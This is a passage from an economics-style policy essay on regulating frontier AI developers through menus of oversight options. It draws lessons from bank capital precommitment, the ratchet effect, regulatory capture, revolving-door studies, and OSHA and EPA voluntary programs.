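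Insurers had taken on little catastrophic AI risk by late 2025. Brokers expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false information from chatbots and copyright violations, but few policies mentioned AI. Some insurers had begun to exclude it, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Almost all policies already excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

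High prices could defeat the purpose of compulsory coverage. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the amount covered, and Trout expects the market to fail above about $500 million. Even if a developer could buy $2 billion of coverage at 6%, it would pay $120 million a year, while a premium based only on the safe developer's true risk would be $2 million. Both developers in Example A would choose oversight, because most of the safe developer's premium would be a charge for the insurer's uncertainty.

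Trout proposes requiring only the leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of coverage for named catastrophes from a highly rated insurer. Captives, which are insurers owned by the developers they cover, would not qualify. The developers could form a mutual insurer to provide the coverage, and if they did not, the government could force existing insurers to share the risk. Trout argues against a law that requires small policies from many AI companies and allows exclusions for catastrophes, because large developers could satisfy it with captives, and nobody new would examine their risks.

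This is a sensible design for a market that does not yet exist, but Trout works for an AI insurance company that could gain from such a law. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and might well judge their safeguards better than a government agency could. But $2 billion is still less than the $4 billion required in Example A, and the mutual would have to use the same imperfect tests as everyone else to measure rare risks.

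### Banks that set their own requirements

Bank regulators have tried letting banks report risks that only the banks can measure. They require banks to hold capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. A riskier bank should hold more capital, but the bank usually knows its risks better than its regulator does, and it has a reason to understate those risks because capital is expensive.

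In the 1990s, international rules began to let banks use their own models to set capital for trading losses. Each bank estimated its value at risk, the loss it had only a 1% chance of exceeding over ten days, and held at least three times that amount in capital. To check the models, regulators compared one-day versions of these estimates with each day's losses. The Federal Reserve's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) asked for comments on a more radical idea called precommitment. A bank would choose its own amount of capital for each period, perhaps three months, and pay a penalty if its trading losses exceeded that amount. *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) modeled how banks would respond.

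This is a menu with a continuous range of options, as Prescott (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital*, recognized. If the penalty is a fine on each dollar of loss above the commitment, the bank does best by adding capital until

chance of exceeding the commitment = cost of a dollar of capital / fine per dollar of excess loss

Suppose a dollar of capital costs one cent per quarter and the fine is one dollar. Every bank then chooses a commitment that it has a 1% chance of exceeding. If trading results follow a bell curve around zero, a bank with a standard deviation of $50 million commits $116 million, and one with a standard deviation of $100 million commits $233 million. The riskier bank commits more without the regulator needing to know which bank is riskier.

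*Designing Incentive-Compatible Regulation in Banking* (Kobayakawa 1998) showed that the riskier bank may also commit less. Suppose one bank loses $50 million in one quarter out of ten, and another loses $1 billion in one quarter out of 200. Their average losses are the same. The first bank commits $50 million in capital, but the second commits nothing, because its chance of any loss is only 0.5%, below the 1% at which committing capital is worth the cost. Precommitment would therefore make the second bank look safer.

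A fine of more than two dollars per dollar of loss would correct this, but a bank that had committed nothing and lost $1 billion would owe more than $2 billion. Prescott also warned that the fines might have to be high. Kobayakawa considered a menu that combines different amounts of capital with different fines. Such a menu helps in some cases, but when rare losses cause the problem, as in this example, a single high fine is probably simpler. Either way, the regulator needs to know a lot about the banks' risks before it can set the fines.

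Ten large banks, including Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Swiss Bank Corporation, tried precommitment for a year from October 1996. Each told its regulator at the start of every quarter how much capital it was committing, and reported its trading result at the end. The banks assumed that the only penalty for losing more than they had committed would be public disclosure. Considine reports in *Pilot Exercise* (1998) that no bank's loss exceeded its commitment and that the banks considered the approach a viable replacement for the existing rules. After the first quarter, Considine, who headed the association that organized the trial, had told American Banker (*In Focus*) that the banks "took a conservative approach" because they did not want regulators and rivals to see them fail.

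The results do not support that confidence. The banks generally committed much less capital than their own models would have required under the existing rules. More importantly, none lost money in any of the four quarters. Parkinson, a Federal Reserve official, pointed out in *Commentary* (1998) that the banks would have passed even if they had committed no capital.

A year was also too short to check the commitments. If each of the 40 commitments had a 3% chance of being too small, and the results were independent, there would still be a 30% chance that all 40 would be large enough. But all ten banks traded in the same favorable markets, so the results were even weaker evidence.

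The Federal Reserve also recognized from the start that a bank close to failure may not care about a penalty it would pay only after failing. Parkinson suggested letting banks choose their own capital down to a fixed minimum. Any bank whose losses exceeded its commitment would go back to the old rules, on stricter terms. By 1998 the international committee that writes bank capital rules was not actively considering precommitment.

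### What banks reported when it mattered

Regulators did let banks use their own models for ordinary loans, and a bank that did so had to hold less capital for loans its model rated as safer. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines individual loans in Germany, where banks moved to this system at different times. In another version of the study, Behn and colleagues report that the models understated the share of borrowers who defaulted by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If 2% of borrowers defaulted, for example, the models would have predicted between 1% and 1.5%.

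Two other findings suggest that honest mistakes do not explain the whole gap, though they could produce one of that size. Banks understated risk more when they had more to gain. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that loans made under the new system required less capital but defaulted more often, and that banks charged higher interest on them. The banks seem to have known about the extra risk when they set the interest rate, but left it out of the figures they gave the regulator.

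Banks' reports of their trading risk show a similar pattern. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng counted the days on which banks lost more than their reported one-day value at risk. When a bank's capital fell, it had more such days in the next quarter, which suggests that it had understated its risk to avoid having to hold more capital. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when regulators most need accurate reports.

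The penalty for understating trading risk was weak. If a bank's losses exceeded its estimates too often, the regulator could raise the multiplier from three to at most four. Suppose a bank reported a value at risk of $70 million when the true figure was $100 million. It would hold $210 million of capital instead of $300 million, and only $280 million even with the maximum multiplier. Even after the regulator caught it, the bank would hold less capital than if it had reported honestly, unless the regulator also made it correct its model.

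One study found that banks overstated their risk. Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang reported in 2008 that losses at Canada's largest banks exceeded the banks' one-day value-at-risk estimates on only two of 7,354 trading days, when accurate estimates would have produced about 74. The banks may have been cautious, or their models may have ignored some of the benefits of holding varied investments. This conflicts less with the other results than it seems to, because a bank with plenty of capital gains little by understating its risk. But since some banks overstate risk and others understate it, a regulator cannot correct self-reported figures by adding the same amount to all of them.

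AI developers probably have more room to understate their risks than banks did. Bank regulators could compare banks' predictions with the results of thousands of loans and trading days, and banks still understated their risks for long enough that researchers could measure it. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes to check developers' predictions against.

### A floor beneath every option

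Jürg Blum proposed a partial solution for banks in *Why 'Basel II' May Need a Leverage Ratio Restriction* (2008). In Blum's model, the regulator cannot always detect a false report and cannot take more from a dishonest bank than the bank has. Blum showed that adding a crude minimum capital requirement that does not depend on the bank's report can lead the bank to report more honestly.

Suppose a bank must hold $8 billion of capital if it reports high risk and $2 billion if it reports low risk. Each billion costs it $50 million a year. The regulator catches one false report in ten and can then take all the bank's capital, but no more. A risky bank that reports low risk saves $300 million and expects to lose $200 million, so it lies. If every bank must hold at least $3 billion, the lie saves only $250 million and the expected loss rises to $300 million, so the bank tells the truth. The minimum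 reduces the gain from lying and gives the regulator more to take, but each safe bank must spend an extra $50 million a year on capital that its own risk does not justify.

International rules have since added a minimum of this kind, equal to 3% of a bank's total exposure. An AI regulator should likewise set minimum duties that apply whichever option a developer chooses. These might include outside tests before release, protection against theft of the model, and prompt reports of serious incidents. They should depend on facts the regulator can see, such as the computing power used in training, and not on the developer's own estimate of its risk.

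In an earlier, 2023 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues find that liability alone fails when developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause, but that combining liability with mandatory tests comes close to the best outcome if the tests are cheap. Suppose a developer with $1 billion expects to earn $300 million from a model that has a 2% chance of a disastrous flaw. Its expected liability is only $20 million (2% of $1 billion), so it releases the model. If a test shows that the flaw is real, the developer expects to lose its whole $1 billion, so it withdraws the model even though it could not pay for the full harm. The paper assumes that the test reveals the harm perfectly, which no current AI test can do.

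Minimum safety duties for all developers also limit the harm when a menu fails to separate risky developers from safe ones. In a version of Example A where developers can pay only $1 billion, duties that cost $40 million a year might cut the risky developer's chance of causing harm from 2% to 1% and the safe developer's from 0.1% to 0.08%. Both developers still choose liability, so the regulator learns nothing from their choices. But the duties prevent an average of $100 million of harm a year at the risky developer. That developer would not have adopted them voluntarily, because they would have saved it only $10 million a year in damages.

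The safe developer also pays $40 million a year, and its duties prevent only $2 million of harm. Across the industry, this floor is worth its cost only if at least 39% of developers are risky. If a disaster would cost $50 billion instead of $10 billion, that threshold falls to just over 6%. The case for a floor is therefore strongest for catastrophic harms, where the regulator is also least able to learn a developer's type from its record.

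Setting the floor too high would make the menu pointless. If the duties cost more than about $79 million a year, liability would cost the safe developer more than the $100 million it would pay for oversight, so it would choose oversight too. Parkinson wanted the minimum for banks to be well below the usual requirement so that banks would still have a reason to manage their risks better. An AI regulator should likewise limit the floor to duties that prevent a lot of harm at a risky developer, and leave the more expensive ones to the options above it.

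## Keeping promises, resisting capture and handling rivalry

Developers choose honestly from a menu only if they trust the regulator not to use their choices against them later. Workers paid by the piece similarly hold back because management may cut the rate next month if they produce too much this month. This is called the ratchet effect, and the FCC's changing menu could also have caused it among telephone companies.

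Take again the regulator that wants serious flaws fixed within a week but would give a less competent developer a month. Suppose the two deadlines cost the developers these amounts each year:

| Developer | Monthly deadline | Weekly deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | $10 million | $25 million |
| Less competent | $30 million | $60 million |

Either developer will leave the market if complying costs more than the benefits are worth. To keep the less competent one, the regulator attaches benefits worth $30 million to the monthly deadline. The competent developer could take the same deal and gain $20 million, so the weekly deadline has to bring benefits of at least $45 million to match that gain. At $45 million, the competent developer accepts the weekly deadline, while the less competent one declines because it would lose $15 million.

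Suppose the arrangement lasts two years and the regulator writes a new menu for the second. A developer that accepts the weekly deadline in the first year reveals that its safety methods are cheap. The regulator can then demand the same deadline for benefits of only $25 million, which leaves the developer no gain. If the developer hides its competence, it gains $20 million each year. To get it to accept the weekly deadline in the first year, the regulator therefore has to offer $65 million. But then the less competent developer also takes the offer, gains $5 million, and leaves before the second year begins. So no menu can separate the two developers while keeping both in the market in the first year.

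### Why firms hide what they can do

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies this problem for a central planner who pays a factory a bonus per unit of output and resets the bonus after one period. A productive factory can hide its productivity by producing as little as an unproductive one would. It weighs the profit it loses now against the profit it protects later. It always hides if hiding costs little, never hides if hiding costs a lot, and hides some of the time in between.

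A higher first bonus makes hiding more expensive. In an example where costs grow with the square of output, the planner gets complete honesty only if the first bonus is at least

s × √(δH/(H − L))

Here H and L are the productivity of the two kinds of factory, δ is the weight on the second period relative to the first, and s is the bonus the planner would pay if it knew the factory's type. When δ is 0.9, the bonus must be 1.34 times s if one factory is twice as productive as the other, and 3.15 times s if it is only 10% more productive. Similar factories are therefore the most expensive to tell apart, and the planner also gains the least from doing so.

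Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, found a stronger result for firms whose efficiency can lie anywhere in a range. If the regulator cannot commit in advance, no first-period contract gets every type of firm to reveal its efficiency. The aircraft example from defense procurement shows why. The firm builds two aircraft, the first at a fixed price. If it spends $1 million more than it needs to on the first, it loses only about $5,000, because it saves nearly $1 million worth of effort. But the government now believes that the firm's inherent cost is $1 million higher, and overpays it by almost that much for the second aircraft.

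When the regulator is only slightly unsure of the firm's efficiency, its best simple policy is to give every type of firm the same cost target in the first period. A regulator that could keep its word would instead offer the ideal one-period menu in both periods and promise to ignore what it learned in the first. Laffont and Tirole doubted that governments can make such a promise, because one administration cannot bind the next. They also pointed out that nobody can write a contract for a technology they cannot yet describe, and this problem applies to next year's AI models.

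### What renegotiation cost French cities

A regulator can also break its promises by being too generous. *The Cost of Contract Renegotiation* (Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort, 2012) examines 49 French city transport networks between 1987 and 2001. Some operators received a fixed subsidy and kept whatever they saved, while others had their costs reimbursed. Contracts lasted five or six years on average. In 17 of the 20 cases where a city changed the type of contract, it moved from reimbursement to a fixed subsidy. Operators that switched to a fixed subsidy received about 41% more than those that had always had one.

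According to the study, an operator on reimbursement has shown that it is not very efficient, so the city has good reason to offer it a generous fixed subsidy to make it start cutting costs. But a fairly efficient operator can foresee this offer and wait for it. The data do not show the ratchet effect, in which cities would have cut the subsidies of operators that had accepted a fixed subsidy early.

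Gagnepain and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if the cities had been able to commit themselves for both periods. On an average network, operators would have gained €8.2 million and taxpayers would have lost €8.0 million. The study puts the total gain at €2.1 million, but only because it estimates that the cities in the simulation, all run by the political right, valued a euro of operator profit at about €1.20. If a euro of profit counts as one euro, the gain is only €0.2 million. The study also assumes that operators chose from a menu, since the records show only the contract each one ended up with.

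This is evidence that firms benefit when regulators keep their promises. The case that the public also benefits is weaker, and for AI it would have to rest on safety improvements that a bus subsidy does not reflect.

### Promises a regulator can keep

The simplest remedy is to fix the terms for longer. If the regulator in the deadline example could promise benefits of $45 million in both years, the competent developer would accept the weekly deadline from the start. The regulator would provide $90 million in total, the same as if it had offered $65 million and then $25 million. But the less competent developer would no longer be tempted, because it would lose money each year.

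If the regulator can promise to leave the menu unchanged for only a few years at a time, whether the menu works can depend on how long each promise lasts. Suppose there are two such periods, and developers value each year's benefits 10% less than the previous year's. If each period lasts two years, the regulator has to offer $61.2 million a year for the weekly deadline, which also attracts the less competent developer. If each period lasts three years, $59.6 million a year is enough, and the menu works because this amount doesn't attract the less competent developer.

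Three years is a long time to freeze safety rules for frontier AI, so the regulator could freeze only the benefits and keep the power to tighten duties when its own tests reveal a new danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limits follow a similar principle, since they respond only to what the regulator itself has learned.

A second possibility is to delay using what a developer reveals. An independent body could hold the developers' choices and give the officials who write the next standard only industry averages until the term ends. This would be reasonable for information about what it costs a developer to fix flaws, but reckless for information about a dangerous model, because the regulator has to be free to act on that at once.

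The regulator could also base each developer's standard on its rivals' results, which economists call yardstick competition. Andrei Shleifer set out the theory in 1985. Suppose three developers take 4, 10 and 16 days on average to fix a flaw. If the standard is the average of all three, the fastest developer can loosen it from 10 days to 12 by slowing down to 10. If the fastest developer's standard is the average of the other two, it stays at 13 days whatever that developer does, so the developer has no reason to slow down.

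There are so few frontier developers, though, that they could all agree to be slow. A developer that published a good safety method would also help its rivals improve and so tighten its own standard, a problem that power companies rarely had to consider. The regulator would have to give developers credit for methods that others adopt.

### Paying to stay hidden

An official may discover that a developer is hiding its competence, perhaps from internal messages showing that its engineers fix most flaws in two days. The developer would lose $20 million a year if the official reported this, so it would pay up to that much for silence. A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the firms it oversees, and protecting the rents from a menu is one reason firms will pay for this.

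Laffont and Tirole analyzed this in 1991, in a model where a legislature relies on an agency that sometimes learns a firm's type. The legislature can reward the agency for reporting what it learns, or it can weaken the firm's incentives so that the firm gains less from hiding its type. Suppose the regulator gives the less competent developer two months instead of one, and meeting that deadline would cost the competent developer $5 million and the other $15 million. The benefits attached to the easier deadline fall to $15 million, and the competent developer's gain from hiding falls from $20 million to $10 million, which halves its incentive to corrupt anyone.

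This remedy is uncomfortable for AI because the developer that is worst at safety now leaves its flaws unfixed for twice as long. Rewarding officials for accurate reports seems better, where the law allows it. The same reasoning counts against very large fines. In Example B, a risky developer would pay its auditor up to $500 million to overlook a hidden risk, and a larger fine would increase the amount it would be willing to pay.

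In 1971, George Stigler argued that industries generally seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out. If this holds for AI, no impartial legislature exists to carry out Laffont and Tirole's advice, and established developers will lobby for menus whose cheapest option is still too expensive for newcomers. *Regulatory Innovation in Telecommunications* describes another implication of interest-group theory, that politicians are unlikely to accept a mechanism that hands decisions to a formula, because they gain from deciding who receives favors. This may partly explain why true menus are so rare. Their complexity, which Ofwat's menu illustrates, may be another reason.

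### Officials with an eye on their next job

A company can win favorable treatment from an official with the prospect of a future job instead of a bribe. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that this exchange can be implicit. Officials see which of their former colleagues got good jobs, and nobody leaves evidence that a prosecutor could use.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, measured how much officials value these jobs. American federal employees who earn more than a certain salary face restrictions on contact with their old agency for a year after they leave, so officials who want to keep a private career open have a reason to stay just below that salary. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarizes an early version of the study, reports that in 13 agencies, more than three and a half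 times as many employees earned just below the threshold as just above it. In those agencies, an average of 32% of employees gave up about 5% of their potential pay. In a later version of the study, the figures were 49% and 7.4%. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found that congressional staff also cluster below a salary that triggers limits on lobbying.

This is good evidence that many officials plan for a private career, but weaker evidence that it makes them lenient. The 13 agencies issued 51% fewer regulations than other agencies, but they also oversee different industries and have more autonomy, which could explain some of the gap. The researchers estimated that doubling the restrictions would reduce leniency by only 2% and the supply of government workers by 0.14%. If so, both the benefits of the restrictions and the common fear that they drive away talent, which ProMarket's *Closing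 the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) also describes, may be exaggerated.

In October 2026, Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, modeled the future job as a stock option. An official who can join a company for a share α of its value V, and who gives up a public career worth K, has an option that pays

max(αV − K, 0)

Suppose the company is worth $100 million, the official would receive a 5% share by joining it, and the official's public career is worth $3 million. The official would gain $2 million by moving. If lenient decisions raise the company's value by 16%, that gain rises by 40%, to $2.8 million. In the paper's illustration, the same decisions also raise the company's debt from 55% to 62% of its value, so the company becomes more fragile as the official's option to move becomes more valuable.

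Much of this follows from the model's assumptions, including that lenient signals make debt grow faster than the company's value. Charles-Cadogan chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to fit data, and states that the paper estimates no causal effect. The paper is about companies with a lot of debt, but its option formula may suit AI developers quite well, because they often pay staff in shares and a single release decision could move the share price.

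The paper also reviews conflicting evidence. One study found that companies get better regulatory outcomes from officials they are about to hire, mainly just before the move. Another found that the prospect of a private job can make credit-rating analysts more accurate, because they want to demonstrate their skill. An AI company might likewise prefer to hire the tester who found its worst flaw.

### How exposed AI oversight would be

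Charles-Cadogan reports that officials respond most to the prospect of outside jobs when their agency has broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries. An agency for frontier AI could easily have all three. Few people can judge a model's safeguards, and developers pay them far more than governments do. An official who annoys two or three frontier developers may also have few other employers to apply to, unlike in the power industry, where there are dozens of companies.

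Auditors would be even more vulnerable to capture if developers chose and paid them, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there, because an auditor with only five possible clients can't afford to lose one. Even if the regulator copied the reforms tested in Gujarat, it would still have to stop developers from hiring their auditors' staff soon after a favorable report.

Having few firms also makes oversight easier. Journalists and legislators can follow every major decision, which would be impossible with thousands of factories, and rival developers have the skill and the motive to notice if one of them gets an easy audit. A regulator could help them by publishing its reasons for each decision. It could also have one body judge a developer's type and another grant benefits, so that a developer would need to win over both.

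### When competition silences the firms that know

Rivals do not always make a regulator better informed. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, consider a regulator that must approve or ban a new technology that only the firms understand. The firms can advise the regulator but cannot prove their claims. The incumbent profits from the existing technology, while the other firms earn nothing unless the regulator approves the new one.

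If the incumbent is the only firm, its advice is reliable, because it recommends the new technology only if it would be better than the old one. A new entrant recommends approval whenever it expects to win the market, however harmful the technology is, so its recommendation is not evidence that the technology is beneficial. Once there are entrants, the incumbent also keeps quiet about a beneficial technology if it expects a rival to win with it.

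Suppose each firm's version has an even chance of being better than the existing product, and the winner takes the whole market. A cautious regulator that bans the technology unless the incumbent recommends it would then get these results:

| Number of firms | Chance that some version is an improvement | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

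With enough firms, a less cautious regulator will approve by default and then make the opposite mistake. If every version would be worse than the existing product, the regulator finds out only if the incumbent's version would have been the best of them, which happens one time in five when there are five firms.

Callander and Li cite the radio company RCA, which told American regulators in the 1930s that FM broadcasts would interfere with its AM stations and with television. The regulators restricted FM, and the public waited more than a decade for it.

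One remedy is to protect the incumbent from competition for a few years after approval. Suppose it values each year's profit 10% less than the previous year's. Ten years of protection will then persuade it to recommend a technology that will eventually ruin it, as long as its own version of that technology earns at least 1.54 times its current profit. With five years of protection, its version must earn at least 2.44 times its current profit. Another remedy is to let the incumbent buy the best entrant, but in the model the incumbent pays nothing, so nobody would have a reason to enter the market.

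Callander and Li name AI as a good fit for their model, and it probably is when nobody can check the advice. But in the model, a product's quality determines both the winner's profit and the benefit to society, so harmful technology is also unprofitable. A frontier AI system could earn billions before it caused a disaster. The incumbent's advice would then be no more trustworthy than anyone else's, and protecting the incumbent from competition would achieve little. The model also leaves out the tools that make a menu work, since its regulator cannot run tests, impose fines or make binding promises.

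### Checking rivals against each other

A regulator with those tools can benefit from having several informed firms. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller in an auction can get buyers to reveal what they know at almost no cost if the buyers' private information is related. The seller does this by making each buyer's payment depend partly on what the others report.

Suppose two AI developers use similar methods, so whether one's model is safe or risky, there is an 80% chance that the other's is the same. Claiming to be safe saves a developer $40 million. A developer that makes this claim also receives a side payment of $13.3 million from the regulator if its rival reports a safe model, but pays the regulator $53.3 million if the rival reports a risky one. A developer with a safe model breaks even on these side payments on average. One with a risky model expects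 to lose $40 million on them, which cancels its gain from lying.

The rival's report plays the same role as the disaster in Riordan and Sappington's scheme, but it arrives immediately. The size of the payments depends heavily on how similar the developers are. If the 80% figures were 51%, the payments would have to be about $1 billion, which few developers could promise to pay.

The scheme also has a serious weakness, because two developers with risky models can both claim to be safe and each collect $13.3 million on top of the $40 million. Callander and Li note that their model also has a truthful outcome, in which three or more firms all recommend what is best for society and the regulator ignores any single firm that disagrees. They set it aside because it requires firms to lobby for something that doesn't benefit them.

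Rivals would be more useful to an AI regulator if they supplied evidence. A developer can test a competitor's public model and give the regulator a method that makes the model misbehave. The regulator can repeat the test, so it does not need to trust the developer's motives. This works for flaws that outsiders can trigger, but a rival cannot see a competitor's internal models or how quickly its engineers respond to a warning.

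### Developers that can leave

All these schemes depend on developers staying. In Example A, the regulator could set the cost of oversight anywhere between $30 million and $220 million and still separate the two developers. Suppose the risky one can move abroad and keep most of its customers, at a cost of $60 million a year. It will leave if oversight costs more than that, so the range shrinks to $30–60 million. If either developer could leave for less than $30 million, the regulator would have to make both options cheaper, and might no longer be able to afford competent supervisors.

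Competent developers may have better offers elsewhere. In the deadline example, suppose another country would give the competent developer a deal worth $35 million a year. To keep that developer, the regulator has to raise the benefits attached to the weekly deadline from $45 million to $60 million, which is what that deadline costs the less competent developer. If the foreign offer is any better, the regulator has to go above $60 million to match it. The less competent developer will then choose the weekly deadline too, and the menu will no longer distinguish between the two.

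Exit can also mislead the regulator. If the risky developers leave the country, the menu will look like a success because those that remain will have an excellent safety record. But the country may still suffer a cyberattack or an engineered disease from abroad, and it will have lost the power to inspect the developers responsible.

Governments can discourage developers from relocating to avoid the menu by applying it to every developer that sells AI models in their market, wherever it is based. The EU's AI Act applies its own duties this way. Under such a rule, a developer can escape the menu only by giving up the market, and few would give up a large one to avoid $100 million of oversight. A small country has much less leverage and would probably have to adopt the same menu as its neighbors. Even a large market gives a government little leverage over a developer that uses its most dangerous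 models only inside its own offices abroad, or that publishes a model for anyone to download.

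## Judging opt-in schemes, from workplace safety to frontier AI

Governments have rarely offered companies a true menu, but they often give special treatment to companies that volunteer for extra duties. Such a scheme works like a menu with two options, because each company can join or stay under the ordinary rules. Four questions help to judge whether that choice reveals anything about the company:

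- Is each option cheaper for the type of company it is meant for?
- Is the difference in reward large enough to influence the choice?
- Can the regulator detect a false choice and punish it?
- Does the regulator act on what it learns?

American regulators have run opt-in schemes for decades, and auditors and researchers have checked whether the companies that joined were better than the rest. The schemes for frontier AI are too new for such a check, and some have not been put into practice.

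### Exempting safe workplaces from inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, launched its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. Member worksites are exempt from routine inspections, but OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. To join, a worksite must have a full safety management system and let a team of three to five people examine it for about four days. Its injury rate must also have been below its industry's average in at least one of the past three years.

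The exemption is worth most to dangerous sites, which least deserve it. Suppose an ordinary site has a 2% chance of a routine inspection each year, and an inspection costs a safe site $5,000 in lost time and a dangerous one $105,000 in lost time and fines. The exemption is then worth $100 a year to the safe site and $2,100 to the dangerous one. The program can still sort the two, but only if getting in costs the dangerous site much more than the safe one, which depends on how well OSHA checks applicants.

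The injury-rate condition is a weak check on small sites. In an industry that averages four injuries a year per 100 workers, an average site with 50 workers would have a mean of two injuries a year and a 79% chance of having fewer than two in at least one of three years. A site twice as dangerous would still have a 25% chance. By 2008, 39% of members had about 100 workers or fewer.

Sites also report their own injuries. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, found discrepancies at 35% of the sites where it could compare the reported injury rate with the one OSHA's reviewers had noted. Some workers said managers used the condition to press them not to report injuries, so a rule meant to admit safe sites may have led some sites to hide their accidents.

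OSHA was also slow to act after deaths at member sites. GAO looked at 30 sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. Five withdrew and OSHA put five on conditional status for a year, but it let 17 stay until their next scheduled review, including one that had three separate deaths. Another site stayed in the program's top tier although inspectors had found seven serious violations after a death there. In the same years, OSHA gave its regional offices targets for recruiting new members, which left officials little reason to expel any. Membership more than doubled, from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008.

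GAO later closed its recommendation on internal controls because OSHA had issued new policies between 2009 and 2011. But the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), which covered fiscal year 2012, found that 157 of 1,834 members had injury rates above their industry's average. OSHA had cited another 79 for serious, willful or repeated violations. Most of these sites stayed in the program, and OSHA's policy let sites with high injury rates remain for up to six years. OSHA replied that injury rates were only one sign of safety and that the vast majority of members had exemplary systems.

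Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (2017) found that 23 of 1,410 members had reported a death or catastrophe between July 2013 and September 2016. That is a small share, but the audit also concluded that OSHA needed better information to identify members where contract workers had died.

Members may well be safer than other sites. OSHA told GAO that their injury rates were about half the average for their industries. But sites get in by reporting low rates, and OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the program. The program could produce the same figures by attracting safe sites, or by admitting lucky ones and encouraging others to underreport.

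### Rewarding cleaner factories with a label

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the Performance Track program from 2000 to 2009 for factories and other facilities that did more than the law required. Each member needed a good compliance record and an environmental management system, and set two to four goals for the next three years, such as using less water. In return, EPA promised public recognition, less frequent reporting and a low priority for routine inspections.

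EPA could not deliver much of this, because the states carry out most inspections. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), only 11 of 57 states and territories gave members a lower priority for inspection. Most members received little beyond EPA's endorsement.

Coglianese and Nash (2014) concluded in *Performance Track's Postmortem* that voluntary programs attract extroverted companies, which want recognition but are not necessarily the leaders in environmental performance. They used 678 survey responses to compare facilities that had applied to Performance Track with facilities that never had. Both groups gave almost the same importance to an exemption from inspections, with average scores of 3.23 and 3.22. Applicants cared much more about recognition as a top performer (4.19, compared with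 3.58) and consulted community and environmental groups more often.

They also interviewed managers at five members and five similar non-members. Managers at the non-members tended to see the program as a distraction from running the business, and one said, "You just can't do everything." The interviews showed no significant difference in environmental performance between the two groups. But the researchers had chosen only facilities with clean compliance records, so the interviews are better evidence about why companies join than about which ones pollute less.

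However, when the EPA Office of Inspector General randomly sampled 40 members, it found that most had better records on compliance and toxic releases than their sector's average, although some had worse. This is compatible with Coglianese and Nash's findings, because a sector's average includes its worst facilities. EPA also screened applicants, and those it accepted had better records than those it rejected. The gap may therefore have come from EPA's screening, in which case the decision to apply revealed little.

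Members' goals were also a poor guide to what they could achieve, because there was no penalty for missing one. Of 30 sampled members that had completed a three-year cycle, only two met all their goals, and the others most commonly met half. EPA staff had encouraged ambitious goals and did not expect members to achieve every one. The 40 facilities in the sample still improved by an average of 16% on the measures they had chosen, although five got worse.

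EPA also rarely acted against members. By August 2006, it had not asked any facility to leave because of compliance violations. A few months later, however, its own database listed significant current violations at 20 of 500 member facilities.

A stronger program would have needed a bigger reward. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash doubt that EPA could have offered one, because there are political limits on what it can give to business. They predict low participation in any voluntary program that requires much of its members. An AI regulator needs only a handful of developers to take part, but it would face the same political limits on what it could offer them.

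### Reducing penalties for companies that confess

Under EPA's 1995 Audit Policy, companies report their own violations, which is riskier than joining a voluntary program. EPA can reduce or waive the penalty if a company finds the violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under it between 1997 and 2003.

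Toffel and Short (2008) argue in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that reporting its own violations is a form of cooperation a company cannot easily fake. The company has to run an internal audit system and draw the regulator's attention to a violation that nobody else may have noticed. They also argue that regulators often destroy the value of a signal by making it too easy to send. For example, an EPA recycling program advertised itself as free and let members decide how much to invest, even if that was nothing.

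They tested whether self-reporting was a reliable sign, using 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had reported their own violations. They matched each of the 688 with facilities in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They then compared the facilities' inspections and toxic releases from abnormal events, such as ruptured tanks, over the next five years.

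| Change after confessing, relative to matched facilities | All facilities | Clean recent record | Recent violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal toxic releases | −20% | −23% | No significant change |
| Inspections | −17% | −23% | No significant change |

Self-reporting violations predicted fewer accidents, but only at facilities that already had a clean record. Regulators seem to have understood this. EPA had never promised fewer inspections in return for self-reporting, yet inspectors made fewer visits to the facilities that improved and visited the others as often as before. The published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) concludes that this relief from enforcement was warranted.

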